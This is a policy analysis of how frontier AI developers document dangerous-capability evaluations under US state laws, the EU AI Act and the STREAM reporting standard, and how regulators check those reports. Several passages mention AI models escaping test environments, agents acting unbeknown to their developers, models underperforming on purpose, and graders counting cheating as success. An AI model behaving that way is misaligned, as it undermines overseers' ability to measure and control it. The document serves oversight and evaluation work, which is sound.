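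The ban on misleading statements could let an auditor examine more, because it is in the same section. To judge whether "scored below our threshold" was misleading, an auditor would probably want to see the results with five attempts and the margin of error. Auditors are entitled to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking, which would make it hard to recalculate anything.

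The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess its internal controls, explain the audit's methods and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If these officials ask for access to the report, the developer can still make the permitted redactions.

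Illinois also requires the summaries in the transparency report to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This could let researchers collect every developer's results automatically. However, the Act doesn't specify a format or a list of fields, so one company could supply a table of scores, number of attempts and confidence intervals while another supplies only a few sentences of text.

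Illinois appears to require transparency reports from January 2027, but these must summarise assessments made under a framework that the state does not require until January 2028. This should matter little in practice because California already requires large developers to have a framework.

### California's register of auditors

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside evaluators of AI. SB 813 sets up a way to recognise "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to CIO Dive, the registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

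The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for these organisations. Applicants must name the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess a model's risks and whether their operations and management are independent of the companies they assess. The EU Code applies much the same independence test to outside evaluators. Once designated, an organisation must report each year on its standards, methods and funding.

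SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court can consider that an audit followed a recognised standard, but the audit does not decide the case. This gives developers a modest incentive to use the scheme. Illinois will require an audit from the day California's criteria are due, and its law says only that auditors must be competent and follow generally accepted standards and best practices. A developer looking for an auditor that Illinois would accept may well start with California's list, although neither law mentions the other.

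### Federal and foreign rules

Federal law could override state laws. SB 53, for example, does not apply where federal law preempts it. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. In September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so it does not displace the state laws or add an enforceable duty to document tests.

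Illinois also lets a developer comply with its act by meeting a federal standard instead, but only if that standard includes equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. Similar clauses in California and New York cover only incident reports, so a developer would still have to meet both states' transparency report requirements.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of very large models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to submit the results to the science ministry. China's rules are more prescriptive. Providers of public chatbots must carry out a security assessment, and a 2024 technical document set minimum sizes for test-question banks and minimum pass rates for the answers. Most of the questions concern unlawful or harmful content rather than dangerous capabilities. The United Kingdom has no comparable statute, and the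 government's September 2026 AI update listed no bill on frontier models.

### Should the law say what a description must contain?

China's document specified both the test and the passing score. The US states let developers choose both, and also decide most of what their descriptions cover. The EU falls between the two. Annex XI specifies what a description must cover, but providers choose their own tests, and signatories of the Code set their own risk tiers.

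The best argument for relying on developers' own frameworks is that tests quickly become outdated, as the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games did within six months. A legislature that had written a benchmark and passing score into law would soon have had to amend it. Developers also know their models best, and most large developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. The state laws made those frameworks binding, so a large developer that fails to comply with its own can be fined.

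But this also gives developers a legal incentive to promise less. A developer that promises 25 business days of testing for every model breaks the law if it allows only 20, while a competitor that promises "appropriate testing" can hardly break its promise. Public criticism may still push the competitor to be more specific, and New York's requirement of detail should help.

If every report had to state the number of tasks, the attempts allowed, the elicitation and the criterion, an official could spot a missing item without being an expert on hacking, and readers could compare developers. SB 53's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law standardises little beyond the headings. Some companies will probably fill in a prescribed list without thinking, which is the usual objection to one, but even a grudging answer gives an official something to question.

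The fact that tests go out of date is a weak argument against a list of this kind. A benchmark can become obsolete in six months, but readers will still need to know the metric, criterion and limitations of its replacement. The better rule would therefore prescribe what a description contains and let developers choose the tests. New York's office could move toward such a rule under its existing powers.

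A developer that sells in both markets would do better to write the EU file first and then shorten it into the summaries that the states require. If it starts with a three-sentence summary and nobody recorded the evaluation settings, it cannot write the full file later.

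## How much do developers publish, and how complete is it?

The AI Office can read a provider's full Model Report, but the public may see only a summary of it or nothing. Many developers publish far more than the EU's Code requires, usually in a system card. Even the more detailed cards leave out information readers need to judge the tests.

### What the public summary can omit

Measure 10.2 of the Code, in Zacherl's copy, requires signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The provider may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Signatories do not need to publish a Model Report summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

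For the invented hacking test, two sentences might be enough: "The model did not reach our cyber tier. Customers get a version with refusal training and filters." A reader might not see any scores, as with the summaries that California requires.

The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the provider will normally decide first. The better reading of Measure 10.2 is that publication is necessary when outsiders could help to find or reduce a risk. For example, a researcher who learns that the provider did not fine-tune its model for hacking could fine-tune a similar model and report how much the score rises. A provider could argue that a public summary is never necessary because the AI Office already has the full report, but the Office always has the full report, so the measure would then have almost no effect.

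The condition matters more for a European or Asian provider that the American state laws do not cover than for companies subject to them. California already requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, whether or not anyone considers them necessary.

### Which secrets are worth keeping?

Developers have good reasons to withhold parts of an evaluation: the details could help someone cause harm, competitors could copy a valuable method, and published test questions could end up in the training data of future models. But publishing lets outsiders find mistakes the developer missed, and it lets other developers learn from its methods. Both benefits are considerable because testing for dangerous capabilities is a young field.

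The danger of publishing hazardous information is a reason to withhold only some details of an evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of information that could be hazardous, such as how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to carry out critical steps of an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. The number of questions in a test, the number of runs and the margin of error don't fall into any of these categories. Developers can also publish parts of a dangerous question. In one of the paper's examples, the developer blacks out the pathogen, the trait to be enhanced and the steps of the answer, but the reader can still see that the question demands a detailed laboratory protocol and is of about average difficulty for the test.

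Concern about leaked questions justifies keeping most of a test private, but it is a weak reason to publish no examples. Publishing one of the hacking test's 200 tasks would reveal 0.5% of the test, and the provider could drop that task from future scores.

Deciding whether to publish elicitation methods is harder. Prompts and tools that greatly improve a model's performance might help competitors and attackers. But without a description of them, nobody outside the company can tell whether a model scored low because it is weak or because the testers did too little to draw out its abilities.

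As a compromise in such cases, STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lets a developer withhold details without losing marks if an independent third party that has seen them provides a statement. The report must also confirm that the developer shared that specific information with the third party.

The usefulness of the third party's statement depends on its wording. "We received a description of the elicitation methods" shows only that the document exists, whereas "we reviewed the methods and consider them at least as good as current best practice" lets the reader rely on the third party's judgement. The reader still has to trust that the third party had enough time and expertise, so the statement should cover those too.

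### How STREAM grades a report

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Its three lead authors each extended an earlier checklist by one of their co-authors, then combined their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, what the scores would show, and what a typical question looks like |
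| Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how people or models graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and other methods used |
| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
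| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected future performance, time for review, and disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, so no test has to meet all 28. For instance, a multiple-choice test does not need a description of its graders.

For each criterion, a report gets 1 point if it includes the minimum information and all or most of the further items listed, 0.5 if it includes only the minimum, and 0 if it includes less. For example, a developer could earn 0.5 for reporting uncertainty by giving a 95% confidence interval. For the full point, it must also state the number of runs and give the interval in the text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. Information that appears only in another document does not count, even if that document is public.

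Version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers, but its authors think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking. Applied to the "adequate" entry for the hacking test in the Model Report, some of its criteria might produce these grades:

| Criterion | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Danger the test concerns | 0 | The entry names the cyber tier but does not describe the attacker. |
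| Meaning of the scores | 1 | It gives the 30% limit, explains the margin and states that the provider set the limit before testing. |
| Number of tasks | 1 | The provider used all 200. |
| Elicitation methods | 0 | It lists the tools and the time limit but does not describe the prompts. |
| Uncertainty | 0 | It gives no margin of error. |
| People in the human baseline | 0.5 | It mentions three professional testers but not how the provider recruited them. |
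| What would change the conclusion | 0.5 | It names a score of 12 out of 40 but does not say whether the provider registered this with an outsider. |

An entry can score badly even if it would give an official plenty of useful information, partly because the scheme's minimum requirements are strict. The provider described its tools, its time limit and three weeks of work, but scores nothing for elicitation because one required item is missing. A regulator that used the scheme would do better to ask for the missing item than to rely on the total.

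The paper considers a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. It awards half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

Meeting the standard doesn't have to take long. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and they provide a three-page template. To discourage empty answers, they replaced vague questions, such as how the developer created the test, with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key.

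A STREAM score measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so it is not a sound basis for judging whether a model is safe. A badly designed test could get full marks if the developer described it thoroughly, because readers could then see its flaws, while a careful test summed up in one line would score close to zero. Version 1 also does not fully cover red-teaming or human uplift studies, which need further information, such as how closely the volunteers resemble the people who might misuse the model.

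### Three reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately, then all three settled differences by discussion or, in a few cases, a vote. They sent their grades to the companies for comment before finalising them.

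| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended version of ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Multiple-choice laboratory tasks from LAB-Bench (its highest count) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its highest count on any test | 5 of 19 |

The same company could report one test much better than another, as the two results for o3 show. Reporting also varied between companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals, and it was the only one that left out human scores.

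Reed and colleagues took the best grade that any report had achieved on each of 23 criteria and found that 16 were at least partly met, including eight that were fully met. Much of the information covered by STREAM is therefore practical to publish, because at least one developer had already published something similar.

Omissions can mislead readers. For example, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its skill was worrying. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the rest. They acknowledge that the virology comparison favors the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

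The choice between versions of that test also affected o3's results. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. A reader might conclude that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which created the test, later used its recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. Still, a warning that the easier version might no longer distinguish between good models would have helped readers.

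For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. It did not publish an example, so readers could not tell whether the questions asked for isolated facts or for a plan with many steps. A model could do well on the first kind and still be of little use to an attacker. The set is also small, so a score near 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, even if the questions were unrelated to one another.

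No report met the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Developers may have left out the first two for fear of helping attackers or competitors. That fear does not explain the third omission well, because neither group would learn anything useful from a statement such as "we would have raised the risk level if the model had beaten the experts on two of these tests".

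A better explanation is that companies want to weigh all the evidence together and do not want a rule to bind them. According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic publishes a threshold for each test but does not state how the results combine. They suggest that companies publish an indicative list of results that would signal a much higher risk, and revise the list later if needed. This seems a modest request, because a company that departs from its list for a good reason only has to give that reason.

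The study covered only three reports, which Reed and colleagues chose partly because they were more detailed than most. Some companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little to compare, so typical practice was probably worse. The graders had also helped to write STREAM, and they accept that others might grade differently. Only one of them made the first assessment of the Gemini report. Three reports from the same few months cannot show a trend, though the graders' impression is that reports have become more detailed over time.

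### One-page cards and wider comparisons

STREAM examines a few tests in depth. EvalCards, the format proposed by Dhar and colleagues, is meant to give an overview of all of a model's tests. Their review of 68 papers, published between 2018 and 2025, sorted the faults in evaluation reports into three kinds:

- **Reproducibility:** the report does not link each ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric, so nobody can repeat the test.
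- **Accessibility:** the results are scattered, missing or too technical, so readers cannot compare models or tell whether a result applies to their own use.
- **Accountability:** safety tests and known limitations are incomplete, and someone who finds an error has no clear way to report it.

The review shows which problems researchers have complained about. It does not measure how often they occur in developers' reports.

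An EvalCard lists the languages and the kinds of input and output tested, and the benchmark, metric, prompting method and score for each ability. Safety tests and outside risk assessments have their own sections. Listing the languages is useful because a company may advertise dozens and test only one. The card for OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, a small open model, lists only English.

The OLMo card gives a metric for each of its nine capability benchmarks but not for its only safety score, 80.6, and it includes no outside risk assessment. The card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base has no safety results. Both models are far smaller than those with systemic risk, so these gaps are weak evidence of how the largest developers report their tests.

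Dhar and colleagues also want every report to come with a form for challenging its claims, a named team that must reply, and published deadlines. STREAM has no equivalent. However, their sample cards have no columns for uncertainty or for the score that would cause concern. A provider that filled in only an EvalCard would leave out the evaluation criteria that Annex XI requires.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers' transparency out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the 2025 edition added new questions and new companies, so the fall doesn't show that every developer became more secretive. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index covers training data, computing power and how people use the models as well as testing, so a company could describe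 its tests well and still lose most of its points in the other areas.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, compared eight developers with the EU Code in November 2025. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5 card described elicitation vaguely, the same kind of gap that Reed and colleagues found in earlier reports. However, a gap in a public card is not a breach of the Code, and the AI Office may have the missing information.

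### Reading newer cards

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra includes results on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, which fall within STREAM's scope. OpenAI reports the number and format of the questions, the threshold and its source. STREAM's criteria also include disclosing how much refusals affected a result. OpenAI does this well by giving two scores, one with refusals counted as wrong and one with them counted as correct. Readers can use these scores to work out that refusals and partial answers affected 16 of the 60 questions.

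The card is weaker on elicitation. OpenAI's statement that it used scaffolding and prompting "where relevant" would not meet STREAM's minimum by itself, because the standard requires a list of methods for each test.

STREAM does not cover tests of safeguards, but its questions are still useful for assessing such tests. For example, OpenAI tested Astra with a fixed set of jailbreaks on biology, violence and hacking. The card explains that other models wrote the prompts, that OpenAI switched off the safeguards outside the model, and that the score is the share of attacks the model refused. It gives 95% confidence intervals. It also warns that older models score lower partly because the models that wrote the prompts had been told to defeat them, so comparing the scores would exaggerate Astra's improvement.

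The description of the test omits the number of prompts, who or what graded the answers, and which score would have delayed the release. It includes no sample prompt, though OpenAI could have published one with the dangerous parts removed. It also doesn't separately report the refusal rate on the half of the prompts that came from an unfamiliar attacking model, which would be the most informative result.

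Anthropic releases some models in two forms, so it is especially important to state which version was tested. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A reader who wants to know what the underlying model can do therefore needs the score for Mythos.

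Even a detailed system card can contain labelling errors. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and two days later corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three parts of the card. It also corrected the effort level at which Fable had done best on one test, from maximum to high, and credited an outside organisation, CAIS, for contributing to a virology test. Under STREAM, a developer that creates a test with someone else must explain its own part in the work.

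Both companies publish dated lists of corrections, but the entries vary in how much they explain. When Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score on MMMU-Pro, a test that uses images, it gave both the old figure (70.7%) and the new one (70.6%). OpenAI revised Astra's scores on its health tests because of a misconfiguration, but its entry does not give the old scores, so a reader who had already used them could not tell from the entry whether the change was trivial.

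### Do reporting standards change practice?

McCaslin and colleagues point to medicine, where the CONSORT guidelines set out what a report of a randomised clinical trial should contain. Many journals endorse the guidelines, so researchers have been able to compare trial reports in those journals with reports elsewhere.

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) compared clinical trial reports in journals that endorsed the CONSORT reporting guideline with reports in other journals. Their review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, although the difference was statistically significant for only five. The largest difference was in describing how researchers kept the next patient's treatment secret until the patient had joined the trial, which 45% of reports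 in endorsing journals did adequately, compared with 22% in other journals.

So reporting was about twice as good on that item where journals endorsed the guidelines, but more than half of the reports still fell short. The guidelines may not explain all of the improvement, because few of the evaluations accounted for other differences between the journals. A journal with careful editors, for example, may be more likely both to endorse CONSORT and to publish complete reports. The review also measured only how well researchers described their trials, not how well they ran them.

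The comparison with AI has further limits. A medical journal can refuse to publish a trial until its authors supply missing information, but a developer publishes its own system card without needing an editor's approval. The machine-learning checklist that McCaslin and colleagues describe as perhaps the most successful in their field has the same advantage as CONSORT, because researchers must satisfy the organisers to present a paper at a major conference. Clinical trials also follow a fairly settled design, which AI tests do not yet have. Trial authors rarely have to worry that describing their methods in full would help someone build a weapon.

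Improving reporting should in one way be easier for AI than for clinical trials, because only a small number of companies develop the most capable models, whereas thousands of research teams publish trials. An outside group can read every major system card and tell each company what is missing, as Reed and colleagues did with three of them. But companies can ignore such a group more easily than authors can ignore a journal editor, so a voluntary standard for system cards will probably achieve less than CONSORT unless customers, investors or regulators start asking for the missing items.

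## Who checks the documentation, and what happens if it falls short?

An outsider who finds a gap in a system card can criticise the developer but cannot compel an answer. The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand the missing information, run its own tests on the model and fine a provider that has broken the AI Act. It has had these powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

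### From a request to a fine

A check usually begins with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider has complied. According to a law firm's guide on Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, identify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can also fine a provider that ignores the request.

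Article 92, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. If the information a provider gives in response to a request is insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model to assess whether the provider has complied with its obligations. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who support the Office. It can do so even if the provider has answered every question well.

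The Commission can require a provider to correct any problem it finds. In extreme cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German trade site's summary of reporting by Heise. It can also make a provider's commitments legally binding.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a provider with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The breach must be intentional or negligent, and the amount depends on how serious it was and how long it lasted. Because the fines are for breaches of the Act, the Commission cannot fine a signatory merely for departing from the voluntary Code, but a departure could be evidence of a breach.

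The Commission can now use all these powers on models released since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission could hardly fine them for a missing evaluation file before then. The leading models of 2026 all came out after the cut-off, so their providers do not get this extra time.

### How the Commission can test a model

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets detailed rules for evaluations. When the Commission demands access, it must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline, and the access must suit the aim of the evaluation. Access can cover the model's parameters, the source code and the computers that host it. Testers may also inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access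 that the provider's own employees have, and can set a minimum speed so that slow responses don't make a thorough test impractical.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of the Commission's activity, to the extent needed to protect the test's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise the provider could learn the questions and train a later model on them, even by accident.

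Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes OpenAI's offer of access while Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions examine Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesman said then that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. etailment reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what providers tell it.

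The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, and it normally finds others through an open call. To judge an expert's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably helpful, because many of the people with the most experience of testing advanced models got it by working for developers. The provider can object to an expert but must give reasons.

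Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The provider also gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the Commission's file without redactions, but not the Commission's internal papers.

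The Commission normally has five years from a breach to impose a fine. If the breach continues, the five years begin only when it ends, so a provider that never wrote an evaluation file could not avoid a fine just by waiting. Each request for information restarts the period, up to ten years in total, not counting time spent in court. Signatories must also keep their evaluation files for ten years, so an old file could still matter in a late case.

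In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power is the closest the EU comes to blocking a release, since the Code does not require providers to wait for the AI Office to approve their Model Reports.

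### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 in August 2026, but accounts differ on the day. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August. The guide on Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman on 26 August as saying that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The Commission does not appear to have published the exact day, so the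 24 August date depends on Mätzler's account.

Virkkunen said in an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

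The safety questions covered model security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent guidance on carrying out external evaluations. A provider that receives both can't easily claim later that it did not know what the Office expected.

Mätzler reports that the request was titled "Simple request for information". The word "simple" could mislead a provider. According to the guide on Mondaq, companies need not answer a simple request about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but they must answer one that the Office issues by formal decision. The guide does not mention this option for general-purpose models, and it says their providers can be fined for failing to respond.

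The companies replied, and Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in early November that the AI Office was still analysing their answers. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents were in Europe. Both companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said these did not give the Commission an overall picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press.

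She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The Code's reporting deadlines cannot solve that problem, because the five days signatories have to report a serious cybersecurity breach start only when they become aware of their model's involvement. Anthropic took until late July to notice intrusions that had begun in April.

Virkkunen said formal investigations were possible. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any, fined a provider, or ordered access to a model under Article 92.

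### Who counts as an independent evaluator?

A provider that has signed the Code needs outside testers before the AI Office gets involved. Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to test each model with systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own staff, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" or an early search found no qualified evaluators.

In Zacherl's copy of the Code, independence partly means that evaluators must be free from the provider's control when they reach conclusions or make recommendations. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect that freedom. Evaluators may still be paid. A company that earns 2% of its income from a provider could probably lose the contract without much trouble, but one that earns 60% would have a strong reason to avoid displeasing the provider. The Code does not set the share of income at which an evaluator becomes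 financially dependent.

Evaluators must also have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets if they need access to them. Appendix 3.4 lists qualifications that would count for any evaluation team, in-house or external:

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk;
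- having developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

These are examples, but the team as a whole must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being tested. Three skilled programmers who had never studied virology would not be qualified to test for biological risk.

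The provider must give both kinds of team adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its written reasoning, raw outputs and internal calculations, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The customers' version of the hacking model refused 171 of the 200 tasks, so outside evaluators who got only that version would learn very little about the model's skill. They may also need the system prompt, relevant training data, earlier test results and enough computing power to repeat long runs.

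The Code gives 20 business days as an example for most evaluations, not as a fixed minimum, but Apollo Research had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI relied on that work to meet Appendix 3.5, it would need to explain why three days were enough.

Another rule bars the provider from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without express permission. Evaluators can therefore reuse a secret test on the next model with less fear that the provider has trained on it.

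### Scoring the evaluators

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. It had selected 20 organisations for their experience evaluating models or their work on AI governance, and experts from 19 took part, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

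Participants responded positively overall but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in a written report published on 21 October. It describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

If the Office adds the scores together, a highly skilled team that depends on one provider for most of its income could score as well as a competent team with no such ties. Setting a minimum score for each criterion would avoid this, but a high minimum for independence could rule out most of the experienced testers.

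The scoring applies to evaluators that providers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) explicitly excluded the Scientific Panel and the experts the Commission appoints for its own evaluations. An organisation could therefore score well enough to work for a provider but still be a poor choice for the Commission, perhaps because it had worked for a provider.

### What can an official learn without the model?

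An official who has only the evaluation file can find missing items by comparing it with Annex XI. Contradictions are also fairly easy to find by reading the file alongside the Model Report, the system card, the Framework and any incident reports. A short calculation may be enough to show that a conclusion goes beyond the results.

Other faults can't be detected from a well-written description, but the official may still be able to find them without access to the model by checking the provider's records, such as logs, code, test tasks and full transcripts. The AI Office can ask for these records because Article 91 covers additional information needed to show compliance. The table applies this to the invented hacking test.

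| Possible fault | Evidence an official needs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The file gives no criterion | The description | Compare it with Annex XI |
| The results do not support the conclusion | The description | Recalculate the margin of error |
| The provider raised its limit after the test | Dated records | Compare versions of the test plan |
| The grader counted cheating as success | All the successful transcripts | Read them, or search them and read a sample |
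| The machines were connected to the internet | Logs | Search for outside connections |
| The testers did too little elicitation | The model | Try better prompts and tools |
| The model underperformed on purpose | The model, ideally with its parameters | Fine-tune it on similar tasks and test it again |

Anthropic's accidental intrusions show how much records can add to a description of the tests. No official could have discovered the open internet connection from a description alone. Anthropic found the affected runs by searching its records, which the AI Office could in principle have requested and searched too. But the Code does not expressly require signatories to keep full logs, so a provider may have deleted them by the time the Office asks.

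*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), a paper on outside testing with more than ordinary user access, argues that external assessments add independence, credibility and a greater variety of methods to the provider's own work. The variety matters most for faults such as weak elicitation, because the team that chose the original prompts will tend to think they were good enough.

In the "adequate" entry for the hacking test, the model solved 10 of the 40 longest tasks with five attempts at each, and the provider promised to reconsider its conclusion if the model solved 12 or more. If the AI Office ran the tasks with 20 attempts and the model solved 13, the provider would have to reassess the risk and probably update its Model Report. But the original entry would not necessarily have been a breach, since the provider had disclosed the number of attempts and the result that would change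 its conclusion.

The "poor" entry for the same test would be harder to defend. It contains only the claim that the model "poses no significant cyber risk", without the criterion and the search for limitations that Annex XI requires, so the provider could be in breach even if the model turned out to be harmless.

### Cost, confidentiality and the case for acting early

Providers understandably worry about cost. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess. Allowing 20 business days for each would take about four weeks if the evaluators worked at the same time, or 16 weeks if they worked one after another. The provider also has to supply computing power and engineers. For a company whose rivals release new models every few months, the delay could cost more than the testing. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for support. The exemption for similarly safe models removes much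 of the burden for minor releases but not for a new leading model, which seems right because outsiders know least about a new leading model.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. The Commission's experts must keep what they learn secret and maintain adequate security, but each additional person with access to a model's parameters increases the risk of theft. The power to switch off logging adds to this risk, because a provider that cannot record what testers do may be slower to notice a theft. The Commission should therefore demand the parameters only when a test requires them, as a check for deliberate underperformance might. Rerunning the 200 hacking tasks would require only an ordinary connection to the version without safeguards.

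Civil society groups have worried more that the Commission would hesitate to use its powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that, before the powers began, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission in an open letter to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, argued that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted regulators to focus on the few providers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. The Commission also faced opposing pressure. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

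Staff numbers support Touzet's advice to concentrate. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. If a full model evaluation took five safety specialists two months, evaluating one leading model a year from each of 10 companies would take 100 person-months, more than a fifth of the current safety team's time. Several of these companies release more than one such model a year.

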